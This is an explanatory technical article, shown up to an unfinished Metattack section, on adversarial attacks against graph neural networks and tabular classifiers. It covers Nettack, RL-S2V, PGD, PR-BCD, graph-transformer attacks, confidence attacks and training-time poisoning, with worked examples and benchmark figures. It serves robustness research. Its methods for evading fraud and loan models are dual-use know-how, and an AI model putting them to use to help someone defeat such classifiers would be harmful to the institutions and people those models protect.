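# Adversarial perturbations on graph neural networks and tabular models

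## What graph and tabular classifiers take in, and how they are attacked

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies items partly by their links to other items, such as the papers a scientific paper cites or the accounts a bank customer deals with. A tabular classifier takes records with named columns, such as loan applications, and scores each one separately. Both kinds of model are used in finance, medicine and computer security, where some people gain from a wrong answer. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the input that causes the model to give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) describe fraudsters who fake connections to several customers with high credit. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) describe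 a fraudulent payment that might pass as legitimate if its amount is changed from 100 to 101 euros.

Real attackers are limited in what they can change. A loan applicant cannot change the date of birth on file, and a spammer cannot delete a friendship between two strangers. Such limits might make a model safe, or they might only stop weak attacks. To tell which, we need some detail about what the model computes.

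### Graphs and the graph convolutional network

A graph consists of nodes and edges, which link pairs of nodes. For a graph with $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, containing that node's attributes. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each row of $X$ records which of 1,433 words occur in a paper. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so nearly all of $A$ is zeros, and an attacker has several hundred times more possible links to add than existing links to remove.

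The usual baseline model is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it reads

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link from every node to itself, so that a node's own features count alongside its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of links plus one. Dividing each entry $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{\tilde{D}_{ii}\tilde{D}_{jj}}$ gives $\hat{A}$. Multiplying $X$ by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours.

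Training sets the two weight matrices. $W^{(0)}$ turns the input features into a smaller set of hidden features, and $W^{(1)}$ turns those into one score per class. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second multiplication by $\hat{A}$ mixes neighbours again, so a node's result depends only on what is within two links of it. Softmax converts each node's scores into probabilities, and row $i$ of $Z$ holds those for node $i$.

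In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node in one large graph. In graph classification, it pools its node representations into a single vector and predicts one label for the whole graph. Molecules are the common case, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, points out that the same step of mixing information between neighbouring nodes is used to classify a paper from its citations and to predict whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth. Most research on attacks concerns node classification.

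### Why neighbours help, and what an attacker does with that

Mixing in the neighbours helps because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar features. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) found it in marriage, friendship, work and many other ties between people. The usual measure is the homophily ratio, the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *Trustworthy Neighborhoods Mining* (2025) lists a ratio of 0.81 for Cora and 0.74 for Citeseer, another citation network. Random links among Cora's seven classes would give about 0.14 if the classes were equal in size. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2026) explains that when the ratio is high, even the simple method of passing known labels along the edges classifies nodes well.

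An attacker can use the same regularity to choose which links to change. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified two-layer GNN without the ReLU step. They proved that on a homophilous graph, a single edge change hurts the prediction for a target node only if it adds a connection to a different class or removes one to the same class. Changes to the target's own links also do more damage than changes further away. The proof assumes an idealised graph in which every node has the same mix of neighbours, though experiments on real datasets showed the same pattern. Many changes that lower homophily still fail as attacks.

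As a small example, a simplified GCN might have one layer and one number per node, and predict the sign of the plain average over a node and its neighbours. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) describes such an average as a variant of the GCN that differs from it by a minor normalisation constant.

Suppose the target node has a score of +0.2 and two neighbours that score +1 each. The average is $(0.2 + 1 + 1)/3 \approx 0.73$, so the prediction is positive. The attacker links the target to nodes that score −1. Two such links bring the average down to $0.2/5 = 0.04$, which is still positive. A third brings it to $-0.8/6 \approx -0.13$, and the prediction flips. If the node had started with twenty neighbours at +1, the attacker would need twenty-one added links, because twenty would leave the sum at +0.2.

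The result also depends on what the attacker may do. Deleting a +1 neighbour lowers the sum by one, exactly as adding a −1 neighbour does, so two deletions and one addition also flip the small node. An attacker restricted to deletions cannot flip it, because the node's own +0.2 remains after every neighbour has gone. The cap on scores matters too, since an attacker free to choose a neighbour's score could flip the small node with a single neighbour at −3. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) makes the general point that one outlier can move a mean arbitrarily far. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) uses the term "breakdown point" for the smallest corrupted fraction of the inputs that can cause unlimited error. Here that fraction can be as low as one input out of the neighbours plus the node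 itself.

In the actual GCN, the weight of a link depends on how many links both ends have, which the plain average ignores. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives from this that an added neighbour with few links of its own has more influence than one with many, which favours the attacker. Suppose the small node's two neighbours in the earlier example have fifteen links each, and the attacker's node has only the new link. The GCN weights are then 0.125 for each old neighbour, 0.25 for the target itself and about 0.354 for the attacker's node. The weighted sum is $0.25 + 0.05 - 0.354 \approx -0.05$, so one added link is enough where the plain average needed three. Counting neighbours therefore gives only a rough idea of how exposed a node is. Still, *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) lists nodes with few links as typical targets,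 along with nodes that differ from their neighbours.

### Whether the test nodes were there during training

Kipf and Welling trained the GCN in a transductive setting, in which the test nodes are already in the graph during training. On Cora the model had the words and citations of all 2,708 papers but the labels of only 140, twenty per class. Hamilton and colleagues built GraphSAGE for inductive learning, in which the test nodes arrive after training, as they normally do on a website where new posts and users appear all the time.

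Whether the test nodes are already in the training graph (the transductive setting) or are new affects what a robustness test can show. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argued that attacking a model with fixed weights is unrealistic in the transductive setting, since the owner retrains the model on the current graph, even if it has been manipulated. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) raises a more damaging objection. Any transductive GNN can be modified to store the clean training graph and, at test time, use it in place of the graph it is given. The modified model is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy, because it ignores every change to the graph, including the attacker's. It would be of no practical use, yet it is an optimal solution to the training problem that was meant to produce robust models.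 This method fails when there are new nodes at test time, because the stored graph doesn't contain them.

### A loan record

A tabular classifier takes in one row at a time. A simplified loan application might look like this:

| Column | Value | Kind of column |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 41 | numeric, whole number |
| Annual income | 48,000 | numeric |
| Employment status | employed | categorical |
| Mortgage debt | 90,000 | numeric |
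| Credit-card debt | 4,000 | numeric |
| Total debt | 94,000 | computed from the two debts above |

Since the model needs numbers, software usually applies one-hot encoding to a categorical column, replacing it with one column per category. Each row has a 1 in the column for its category and a 0 in the others.

A record must satisfy rules called feasibility constraints to be accepted as valid. Type constraints fix the form of a value; for example, age must be a whole number, and exactly one employment category must hold a 1. Range constraints set limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. Mutability constraints specify whether the attacker can change a column; for example, an applicant can change a declared income far more easily than a date of birth. Other constraints relate columns to each other, such as the formula that makes total debt the sum of mortgage and credit-card debt, or a lender's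 rule that caps the loan at some share of income. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial fraud models, does not count attacks that break such rules, because they produce invalid financial records.

Researchers do not always enforce all of this. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, lets the attacker change every column the model uses, and notes this as a limitation. Such a test probably overstates what a real attacker could do with the same method.

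### The vocabulary of attacks

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing the model, as when the applicant adjusts the declared income. A poisoning attack changes the data before training, so that the model learns something wrong. Tabular foundation models do not fit this distinction neatly, because they read a set of labelled example rows each time they make a prediction. An attacker can corrupt those rows without any training, which *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* calls context poisoning.

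The budget is the largest amount of change the attacker may make. On graphs it is normally the number of changed entries in $A$ and $X$, with each undirected link counted once. Zügner and colleagues gave their attack, Nettack, a budget equal to the target's number of links plus two. In the averaging example, this budget allows four changes for the node with two neighbours, where the attack needs three, and twenty-two for the node with twenty neighbours, where it needs twenty-one. A budget that grows with the neighbourhood therefore cancels the protection of having many neighbours. A robustness figure means little without the budget used to measure it. For records, the budget is usually a limit $\epsilon$ on the distance between the original record $x$ and the changed one $x'$, written $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$. This distance is the number of changed columns when $p = 0$, the straight-line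 distance when $p = 2$, and the largest change in any one column when $p = \infty$.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure, weights and training data, which is the worst case for the defender. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Definitions of these terms vary. The black-box attacker in the survey by Jin and colleagues still has the full adjacency and feature matrices, whereas the one in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues has only input-output pairs.

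An attacker without the model's weights can train a surrogate model, compute the attack on it, and hope that the attack transfers to the target. Nettack does this with a simplified GCN. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weaker protection than it may seem, at least where the attacker can get similar data.

### How this differs from attacking images

Much of the theory of adversarial perturbations comes from image classifiers, and part of it applies poorly to graphs and tables. Pixels take nearly continuous values, so an image attack can compute the gradient, the direction in which tiny changes raise the model's error fastest, and shift every pixel slightly in that direction. Links and categories are discrete, so an attack must make whole changes, such as adding or removing a citation. When Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient with the actual effect of flipping a link, the two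 often did not match, sometimes even in sign.

Attacks designed for images can produce invalid records when applied to tables. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports a test of HopSkipJumpAttack, an image attack, on records of network traffic. The connection state is a categorical column that should hold a single 1 after encoding, but the attack inserted values as high as 247,739. Any validity check would reject such a record, and a careless evaluator might then conclude that the model was robust. However, a version of the same attack that respected the constraints produced valid adversarial records with little extra time, so the model was still vulnerable.

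A small pixel distance is a fair sign that nothing important in an image has changed, because people can look at the image and confirm that a cat is still a cat. Nobody can do this for a graph with thousands of nodes. People can read a tabular record, but that does not tell them whether the right decision is still the same, and numerical distance is a poor guide. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that switching "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one column, yet a lender may be right to refuse the loan as a result.

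In a graph, changing one node can alter another node's prediction. Zügner and colleagues describe a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and edits them to change the classification of an account outside the fraudster's control. They call this an influencer attack, as opposed to a direct attack, which changes the target's own links and features. The dependence between nodes helps the attacker here, though it could have made predictions harder to shift, because each one draws on many nodes instead of one. Against a two-layer GCN with fixed weights, the attacker can work from any node within two links of the target. In an ordinary tabular classifier with fixed weights, one applicant's edits don't affect any other applicant's result, so the attacker has to change the target record itself.

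## Changing edges and node features after training

An attacker with a fixed budget still has to work out which changes to spend it on. If the model $f_\theta$ keeps its trained weights $\theta$ and the attacker changes only links, the task is

$$\max_{A'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A' - A\|_0 \le \Delta .$$

Here $A'$ is the changed adjacency matrix, $\Delta$ is the budget, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that rises as the predictions get worse. The factor of one half is needed because each undirected link has two entries in $A$. Flipping a link means adding it if it is absent and removing it if it is present. Cora has 3.7 million pairs of papers, so there are 6.7 trillion ways to flip two links and more than $10^{30}$ ways to flip five.

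Links are discrete, so the attacker cannot take an ordinary gradient step. The attacker could instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of flipping each link, then flip the link with the largest gradient.

The gradient forecast can be far off, as the small node from the averaging example shows. The node has a score of +0.2 and two neighbours at +1, so its average is 0.73. If the attacker adds a neighbour at −1 with weight $a$, the average becomes $(2.2 - a)/(3 + a)$, whose slope at $a = 0$ is −0.58. Based on that slope, two such links should lower the average to −0.42 and flip the prediction, but they actually lower it to 0.04. Removing one +1 neighbour has a larger effect than forecast, lowering the average by 0.13 instead of 0.09. An attacker who ranked links by gradient would therefore overrate additions and underrate deletions in this example.

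### Nettack

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, calculates the exact effect of each allowed change, but on a simpler surrogate model. It aims at one target node $v_0$, whose current class is $c_{old}$. They allowed for retraining, which makes the problem harder than the one above because every candidate graph would need its own trained model. To avoid this, they kept the surrogate's weights fixed at the values learned from the clean graph, then trained the real target model on the changed graph.

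The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step. With nothing between them, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$:

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\hat{A}XW^{(0)}W^{(1)}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right).$$

Softmax shifts the log-probabilities of all classes by the same amount, so it does not affect which class is ahead, and the attack can use the raw scores. Its loss is a margin, the score of the strongest rival class minus the score of the old class:

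$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \ne c_{old}} \left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v_0 c} - \left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v_0 c_{old}}.$$

Once this is above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

In each round, Nettack lists the changes the attacker could make and discards those that fail either of two plausibility tests, one on the distribution of links per node and one on which words occur together. It then scores each remaining link flip by computing $\mathcal{L}_s$ on the graph with that link flipped.

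Feature flips are easier to evaluate because the margin is linear in $X$ once the rival class $c$ is fixed, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a change. For feature $i$ of node $u$, the gradient is $[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0 u}\,(W_{ic} - W_{i c_{old}})$, the influence of node $u$ on the target times the degree to which word $i$ favours the rival class. Nettack only has to check that the change is possible, since a word that is already present cannot be added.

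The attack then makes the single change with the highest score, whether to a link or to a feature, and starts the next round on the changed graph. It stops when the budget runs out. Because the search is greedy, it can miss two changes that work well only in combination.

Scoring millions of link flips would be slow if each one needed a new matrix product. However, $XW$ does not depend on the links, so only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ matters. For two different nodes $u$ and $v$, the entry is

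$$\left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\left(\frac{a_{uv}}{d_u} + \frac{a_{uv}}{d_v} + \sum_k \frac{a_{uk}a_{kv}}{d_k}\right),$$

where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the nodes share a link and $d_u$ is the number of links of $u$ plus one. The sum runs over the neighbours that $u$ and $v$ have in common. Flipping the link between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes $d_m$ and $d_n$ by one, and within the sum it affects only the terms for $k = m$ and $k = n$. Nettack subtracts the old terms and adds the new ones, which takes the same few operations however large the graph is.

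If the attacker controls a set $\mathcal{A}$ of nodes, each node has $D$ features, and $h$ nodes lie within two links of the target, the running time is

$$O\big(\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (N h + D)\big).$$

In each of the $\Delta$ rounds, the attack tries up to $N$ links and $D$ features for every controlled node, and each link flip requires updating up to $h$ entries.

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, and on two other graphs. In each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the widest margin, the ten with the narrowest, and twenty at random. They allowed Nettack two more changes than the target had links, then retrained a GCN on the changed graph. The table shows the share of targets that this GCN classified correctly.

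| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to other classes, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, through five neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

On the web, a direct attack might mean buying followers or rewriting a page. In the influencer attack in the last row, the attacker could edit only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. On Cora-ML, this attack did less damage than adding random links to the target, even though an algorithm chose its edits, so access to the target mattered more there than the algorithm.

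On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, the model still classified 41% of the targets correctly under the gradient attack, but 6% under Nettack. An evaluator who had tried only the weaker gradient attack would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Direct attacks also worked on a GCN that kept its original weights, which is the easier case for an attacker. On Cora-ML, the same changes also cut the share of correct predictions from 0.84 to 0.17 for Column Network, another graph-convolution model, and from 0.82 to 0.02 for DeepWalk, which learns node representations without labels. A direct attack did serious damage even when the attacker computed it from only the 10% of the graph nearest the target, but the influencer attack needed about 75%.

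These results are all from 2018 and cover only undefended models. Nettack's weakness is its surrogate model, because the effects it calculates are exact only for a model without ReLU.

### Attacking with predictions alone

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V, an attack that needs only the labels the target model predicts. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. Here, each action adds or removes a link. The program receives a reward only after the last permitted change, +1 if the model's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. It learns a function $Q$ that estimates the final reward for each possible next action, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. It picks one end of the link and then the other, which takes about $2N$ estimates in a graph of $N$ nodes,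 instead of the $N^2$ needed to consider every pair. Since $Q$ is itself a graph neural network, the attack can propose changes to graphs that $Q$ was not trained on.

The first test of RL-S2V was on graph classification, using 15,000 random graphs that each consisted of one, two or three disconnected pieces. The target model had to predict the number of pieces. A simple program can count them exactly, so the experimenters could reject any change that altered the right answer. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, RL-S2V cut the accuracy of a model with two rounds of neighbour mixing from 93.2% to 42.9%, while a model with five rounds fell only from 99.1% to 91.3%. But on graphs of 90 to 100 nodes, the five-round model fell from 98.2% to 64.7%, so the extra rounds gave little protection there. The attack also worked on new graphs without querying the model, cutting the two-round model's accuracy on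 the smallest graphs from 94.7% to 44.0%.

Dai and colleagues also tested the gradient flip, which adds or deletes whichever link has the largest gradient. Against the five-round model on the smallest graphs, it did no better than random changes, and both left the accuracy at 97.7%. They suggest this is because the pooling step sends the gradient back to every node, so the gradients for different links are much the same.

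The node classification tests allowed an attacker to delete only one link, no more than two links away from the target. Few links qualify, so it was possible to try them all. The accuracy of a GCN on Cora was 81.0% before any attack, 71.3% after the gradient flip, 71.2% after RL-S2V and 70.7% after the exhaustive search. No attack within that limit could have lowered the accuracy below 70.7%. The limit itself guarantees this, whereas most tests in this literature show only that particular attacks failed. With two changes allowed, however, the accuracy fell to 60% or lower.

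Exhaustive search is not practical much beyond this point. A greedy version tries every possible flip of one link, keeps the best one and repeats. On Cora, each round takes 3.7 million model runs if the attacker may flip any link, or about an hour at a millisecond per run. Limiting the attacker to the target's own links reduces this to 2,707 runs. Nettack is in effect the same greedy search, but it uses the surrogate so that each trial takes little compute.

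Reinforcement learning avoids the repeated search but must learn from a single reward at the end of each attempt. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a survey, reports that ReWatt, a later method that rewires links, outperformed the original, RL-S2V. ReWatt's designers credit this partly to a better balance between added and removed links.

### Working with fractions of a link

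Greedy attacks commit to one change at a time and never take it back. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, optimised all the changes together by letting links take fractional values during the search. They gave every pair of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and set

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\,s_{ij},$$

so that $s_{ij} = 0$ leaves the link as it was and $s_{ij} = 1$ flips it. The GCN formula accepts fractional links, which means that the attacker can take ordinary gradient steps on $s$.

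If the total of the $s_{ij}$ exceeds the budget after a step, a projection subtracts the same number $\mu$ from every entry, then sets entries below 0 to 0 and entries above 1 to 1. The value of $\mu$ is chosen so that the new total equals the budget. With a budget of one change and entries of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, $\mu$ is about 0.33 and the entries become about 0.57, 0.27, 0.17 and 0.

The attacker needs a graph in which each link is either present or absent. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each $s_{ij}$ as the probability of flipping that link, drew 20 random graphs, and kept the most damaging one within the budget. Their method is called the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack.

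The attack could change 5% of the links, about 270 on Cora. It raised the GCN's error rate on the test papers from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack that also left the weights fixed raised it to 25.2%. A random method that deletes links within classes and adds links between them raised it only to 18.9%. On Citeseer, the attack raised the error rate from 28.9% to 37.1%.

PGD has two weaknesses. It searches over graphs with fractional links, which don't occur in actual use, so a set of changes that works at 0.3 of a link each may fail after the random draw. It also stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes.

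### Why the loss matters

An attack on a single node uses its whole budget on that node, and maximising cross-entropy is often good enough. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. An attack on overall accuracy has to share one budget among thousands of nodes, and the loss determines where the changes go. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that on large graphs the cross-entropy often rose during an attack while the accuracy did not fall.

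The shape of the logarithm explains this. Suppose one change pushes a node from $p = 0.05$ to $p = 0.01$. The model already had this node wrong, so the attack gains nothing, yet the loss grows by 1.6. In a two-class problem, pushing another node from $p = 0.55$ to $p = 0.45$ flips a correct prediction but adds only 0.2 to the loss. An attack that maximises the total loss will make the useless change first.

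Margin losses use the gap $m$ between the score of the strongest rival class and the score of the correct class, which is negative when the model is right. Maximising $m$ itself rewards changes to nodes that are already misclassified. The Carlini-Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on images, is $\min(m, 0)$, so a node stops counting once its prediction has flipped. However, a node far from flipping counts as much as one close to flipping. In the worst case, the attack uses its whole budget on nodes that the model classifies with high confidence, and none of them flips.

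The Carlini-Wagner loss causes another problem in PGD. Each projection subtracts $\mu$ from every link variable. Once a node's prediction has flipped, its link variables no longer get a gradient to offset the subtraction, so they shrink until the prediction flips back.

Geisler and colleagues proposed $\tanh(m)$ instead. This curve is steepest at $m = 0$ and nearly flat far from it on both sides, so the attack focuses on nodes close to flipping and keeps pushing nodes that have just flipped so that they stay misclassified. For greedy attacks, they used a masked cross-entropy, averaged only over the nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

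The choice of loss made a large difference. With a budget of 10% of the links on Cora-ML, PGD reduced the accuracy of a GCN from 82.7% to 75.1% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, to 72.0% with cross-entropy and to 66.2% with the tanh margin. The greedy attack reduced it to 73.6% with cross-entropy and 64.1% with the masked version. The model and the budget were the same throughout, so a poor choice of loss could have led an evaluator to overstate the model's robustness by about nine points. However, when the changes computed on the GCN were applied to a model with a more robust kind of averaging, cross-entropy was slightly stronger than the tanh margin, leaving an accuracy of 74.5% compared with 75.8%.

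### Graphs with millions of nodes

Memory requirements limited early gradient attacks to small graphs. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, an attack that stores every pair of nodes needs around 20 GB. The full adjacency matrix alone takes 115 GB for a graph of 169,000 arXiv papers and 24 terabytes for Products, which has 2.4 million nodes. Dai and colleagues attacked a transaction graph of similar size, but only by deleting one link near the target.

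Geisler and colleagues got round the limit by considering a small random sample of pairs at a time. Their attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), starts with a random block of candidate pairs and takes a PGD step on only those pairs. The projection sets many of the variables to zero. The attack replaces these pairs with new random ones and keeps the rest. If more than half of the block is still above zero, it also replaces the weakest pairs, so that half the block is new. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs, fine-tunes the ones it has and samples a real graph. The extra memory depends on the size of the block instead of the number of pairs in the graph. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, flips the links with the largest gradients in each block.

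On small graphs, attacks that sampled node pairs were about as strong as one that considered every pair. With 10% of the links in Cora-ML changed, PR-BCD left the GCN at 64.5% accuracy and GR-BCD at 62.2%, compared with 66.2% for PGD over all pairs. On the arXiv graph, training a model and attacking it together took less than two minutes. On Products, changing about 2% of the links brought accuracy below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a model that ignores the links.

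For single targets, they combined the method with PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs, and attacked a citation graph of 111 million papers using 11 GB of memory. They estimated by extrapolation that earlier attacks would have needed about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes). The attack succeeded about 90% of the time when the number of changed links equaled a quarter of the target's link count. They also found that large graphs were more fragile than small ones.

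Comparisons with PR-BCD also show how much Nettack's linear surrogate weakens the attack. PR-BCD computes gradients on the target model itself, and it was slightly stronger than Nettack on every model tested on Cora-ML. Its lead was larger over SGA, an attack for larger graphs that uses the same kind of linear surrogate. On the arXiv graph, with a budget equal to a quarter of the target node's links, PR-BCD fooled a GCN 92% of the time and SGA 58%.

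None of these attacks is guaranteed to find the most damaging change. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes a PR-BCD attack on the arXiv graph with blocks of one million node pairs and 200 rounds of sampling, which can examine at most 200 million of the graph's roughly 14 billion pairs, or less than 2%. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

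### Graph transformers

PGD and PR-BCD need a model that responds smoothly to fractional links, which graph transformers don't do. In many of these models, every node can use information from every other node, linked or not, and the graph's structure enters through positional encodings, which are extra inputs that describe a node's position in the graph. Graphormer, for example, looks up a learned vector for each node based on its number of links and a learned value for each pair of nodes based on the length of the shortest path between them, so it has no vector for a node with 2.3 links.

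Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, built smooth versions of five such models. Each had to match the original exactly on real graphs, change continuously between them, and take a reasonable amount of compute. They interpolated between Graphormer's vectors for the number of links, so a node with 2.3 links gets 70% of the vector for two and 30% of the vector for three. A link with a weight of 0.01 should hardly shorten any path, so they set each link's length to one divided by its weight, which makes that link 100 steps long. They then interpolated between whole-number path lengths in the same way.

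Once the attacks had usable gradients, the models proved fragile, in some cases more so than ordinary GNNs. In the worst results, on two graph-classification datasets where the attacker could add nodes, changing 2% of the edges halved the accuracy. The standard attacks had failed only because they lacked such gradients.

### Attacks on confidence

An attacker may also change a model's confidence scores without changing any of its predictions. This matters where people act on those scores. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraud score that drops from 99% to 60%. The model still labels the account as fraudulent, but the case may now wait for a human reviewer.

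A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Dang and colleagues attacked calibrated GCNs with full knowledge of the model, changing only the target's links.

Lowering the confidence without changing the label proved difficult. An earlier objective from image attacks shrinks the gap between the two most likely classes, so changing one link too many puts the second class ahead. The paper's method instead pushes all the class probabilities towards being equal. It gives less weight to links that seem likely to flip the label, tries to restore the label if it flips, and tracks several candidate graphs at once. In one comparison, it succeeded on all 100 targets and lowered the confidence by 0.36 on average, while a simpler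 gradient attack succeeded on 76 and lowered it by 0.29. Much of the effect requires no optimisation, since random changes to the target's links lowered the confidence by 0.24.

The attack's effect depended heavily on the calibration method. On PubMed, CaGCN, which spreads confidence scores along the links, had a calibration error of 0.152 under the full attack and 0.052 under the simple version. DCGC, which reweights the links themselves, had errors of 0.065 and 0.062, respectively. Attacks that raised confidence were less reliable, and they lowered the calibration error in six of the twenty reported combinations of dataset and calibration method.

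Dang and colleagues also worked out the worst case, in which an attacker lowers every confidence to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, without changing any label. The calibration error would then equal the accuracy minus $1/K$, so it would be higher for more accurate models. A seven-class model with 85% accuracy could reach an error of 0.71. On Cora, which has seven classes, their confidence-lowering attack could change only a few links near the target, and the highest error it produced was 0.125, far below the worst case.

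## Corrupting the graph before training

If the model's owner retrains on the current graph, a link changed before training can affect the weights as well as the input. The attacker chooses a graph, the victim trains a model on it, and the attacker succeeds to the extent that the trained model makes mistakes. This gives one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{A'} \; \mathcal{L}_{atk}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{train}\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\|A' - A\|_0 \le \Delta .$$

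The best weights $\theta^*$ depend on $A'$ when the graph is corrupted before training, whereas $\theta$ is constant in an evasion attack. Evaluating a candidate graph exactly therefore requires training a model on it. Cora-ML has 3.9 million pairs of papers, so trying each possible flip once would take 3.9 million training runs. Nettack avoided this by keeping its surrogate's weights fixed.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) tackles the two-level problem directly with an attack now known as Metattack. The attack aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph instead of on one target. The attacker can see the links, features and known labels, but not the victim's model.

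The attacker wants the model to misclassify the unlabelled nodes but does not know their true classes, so $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ has to be a substitute for the true loss on those nodes. One option is the loss on the labelled nodes, because a model that cannot fit those will probably do badly on the rest, although a model can also fit them perfectly and still do badly elsewhere. The other option is to train a model on the clean graph, use its predictions as guessed labels for the unlabelled nodes, and maximise the loss against those guesses.

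### The gradient through training

Suppose the victim trains by gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, starting from random weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}(\theta_t, A).$$

Every step uses the graph, so a small change to the entry $a$ for one link shifts every later set of weights. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ gives

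$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{da} = \frac{d\theta_t}{da} - \alpha\left[\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{train}}{\partial\theta\,\partial a} + \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{train}}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{d\theta_t}{da}\right], \qquad \frac{d\theta_0}{da} = 0.$$

The starting value is zero because the initial weights do not depend on the graph. After $T$ steps, the effect on the attacker's loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{atk}}{da} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{atk}}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{atk}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{da}.$$

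This is the meta-gradient. Its first term is the ordinary gradient with the weights held fixed, and its second is the effect of the link on what the model learns. Researchers normally use meta-gradients to tune hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the step size. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and tunes it to make the trained model worse.

A model with a single weight $w$ shows why the second term matters. The model scores a node as $w$ times the average feature of the node and its neighbours. Its one training node has a correct score of +1. That node and its only neighbour both have a feature of +1, so the average is 1. Starting from $w = 0$, one training step of size 0.5 on the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot 1 - 1)^2$ gives $w = 0.5$. A test node elsewhere in the graph, also with an average of 1, then gets a score of +0.5.

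The attacker now links the training node to three nodes at −1, which lowers that node's average to −0.2. The same training step gives $w = -0.1$, and the test node's score becomes −0.1. Its prediction has flipped, although nothing near it changed. With the weights held fixed, the gradient for those three links would have been zero.

### How Metattack chooses its links

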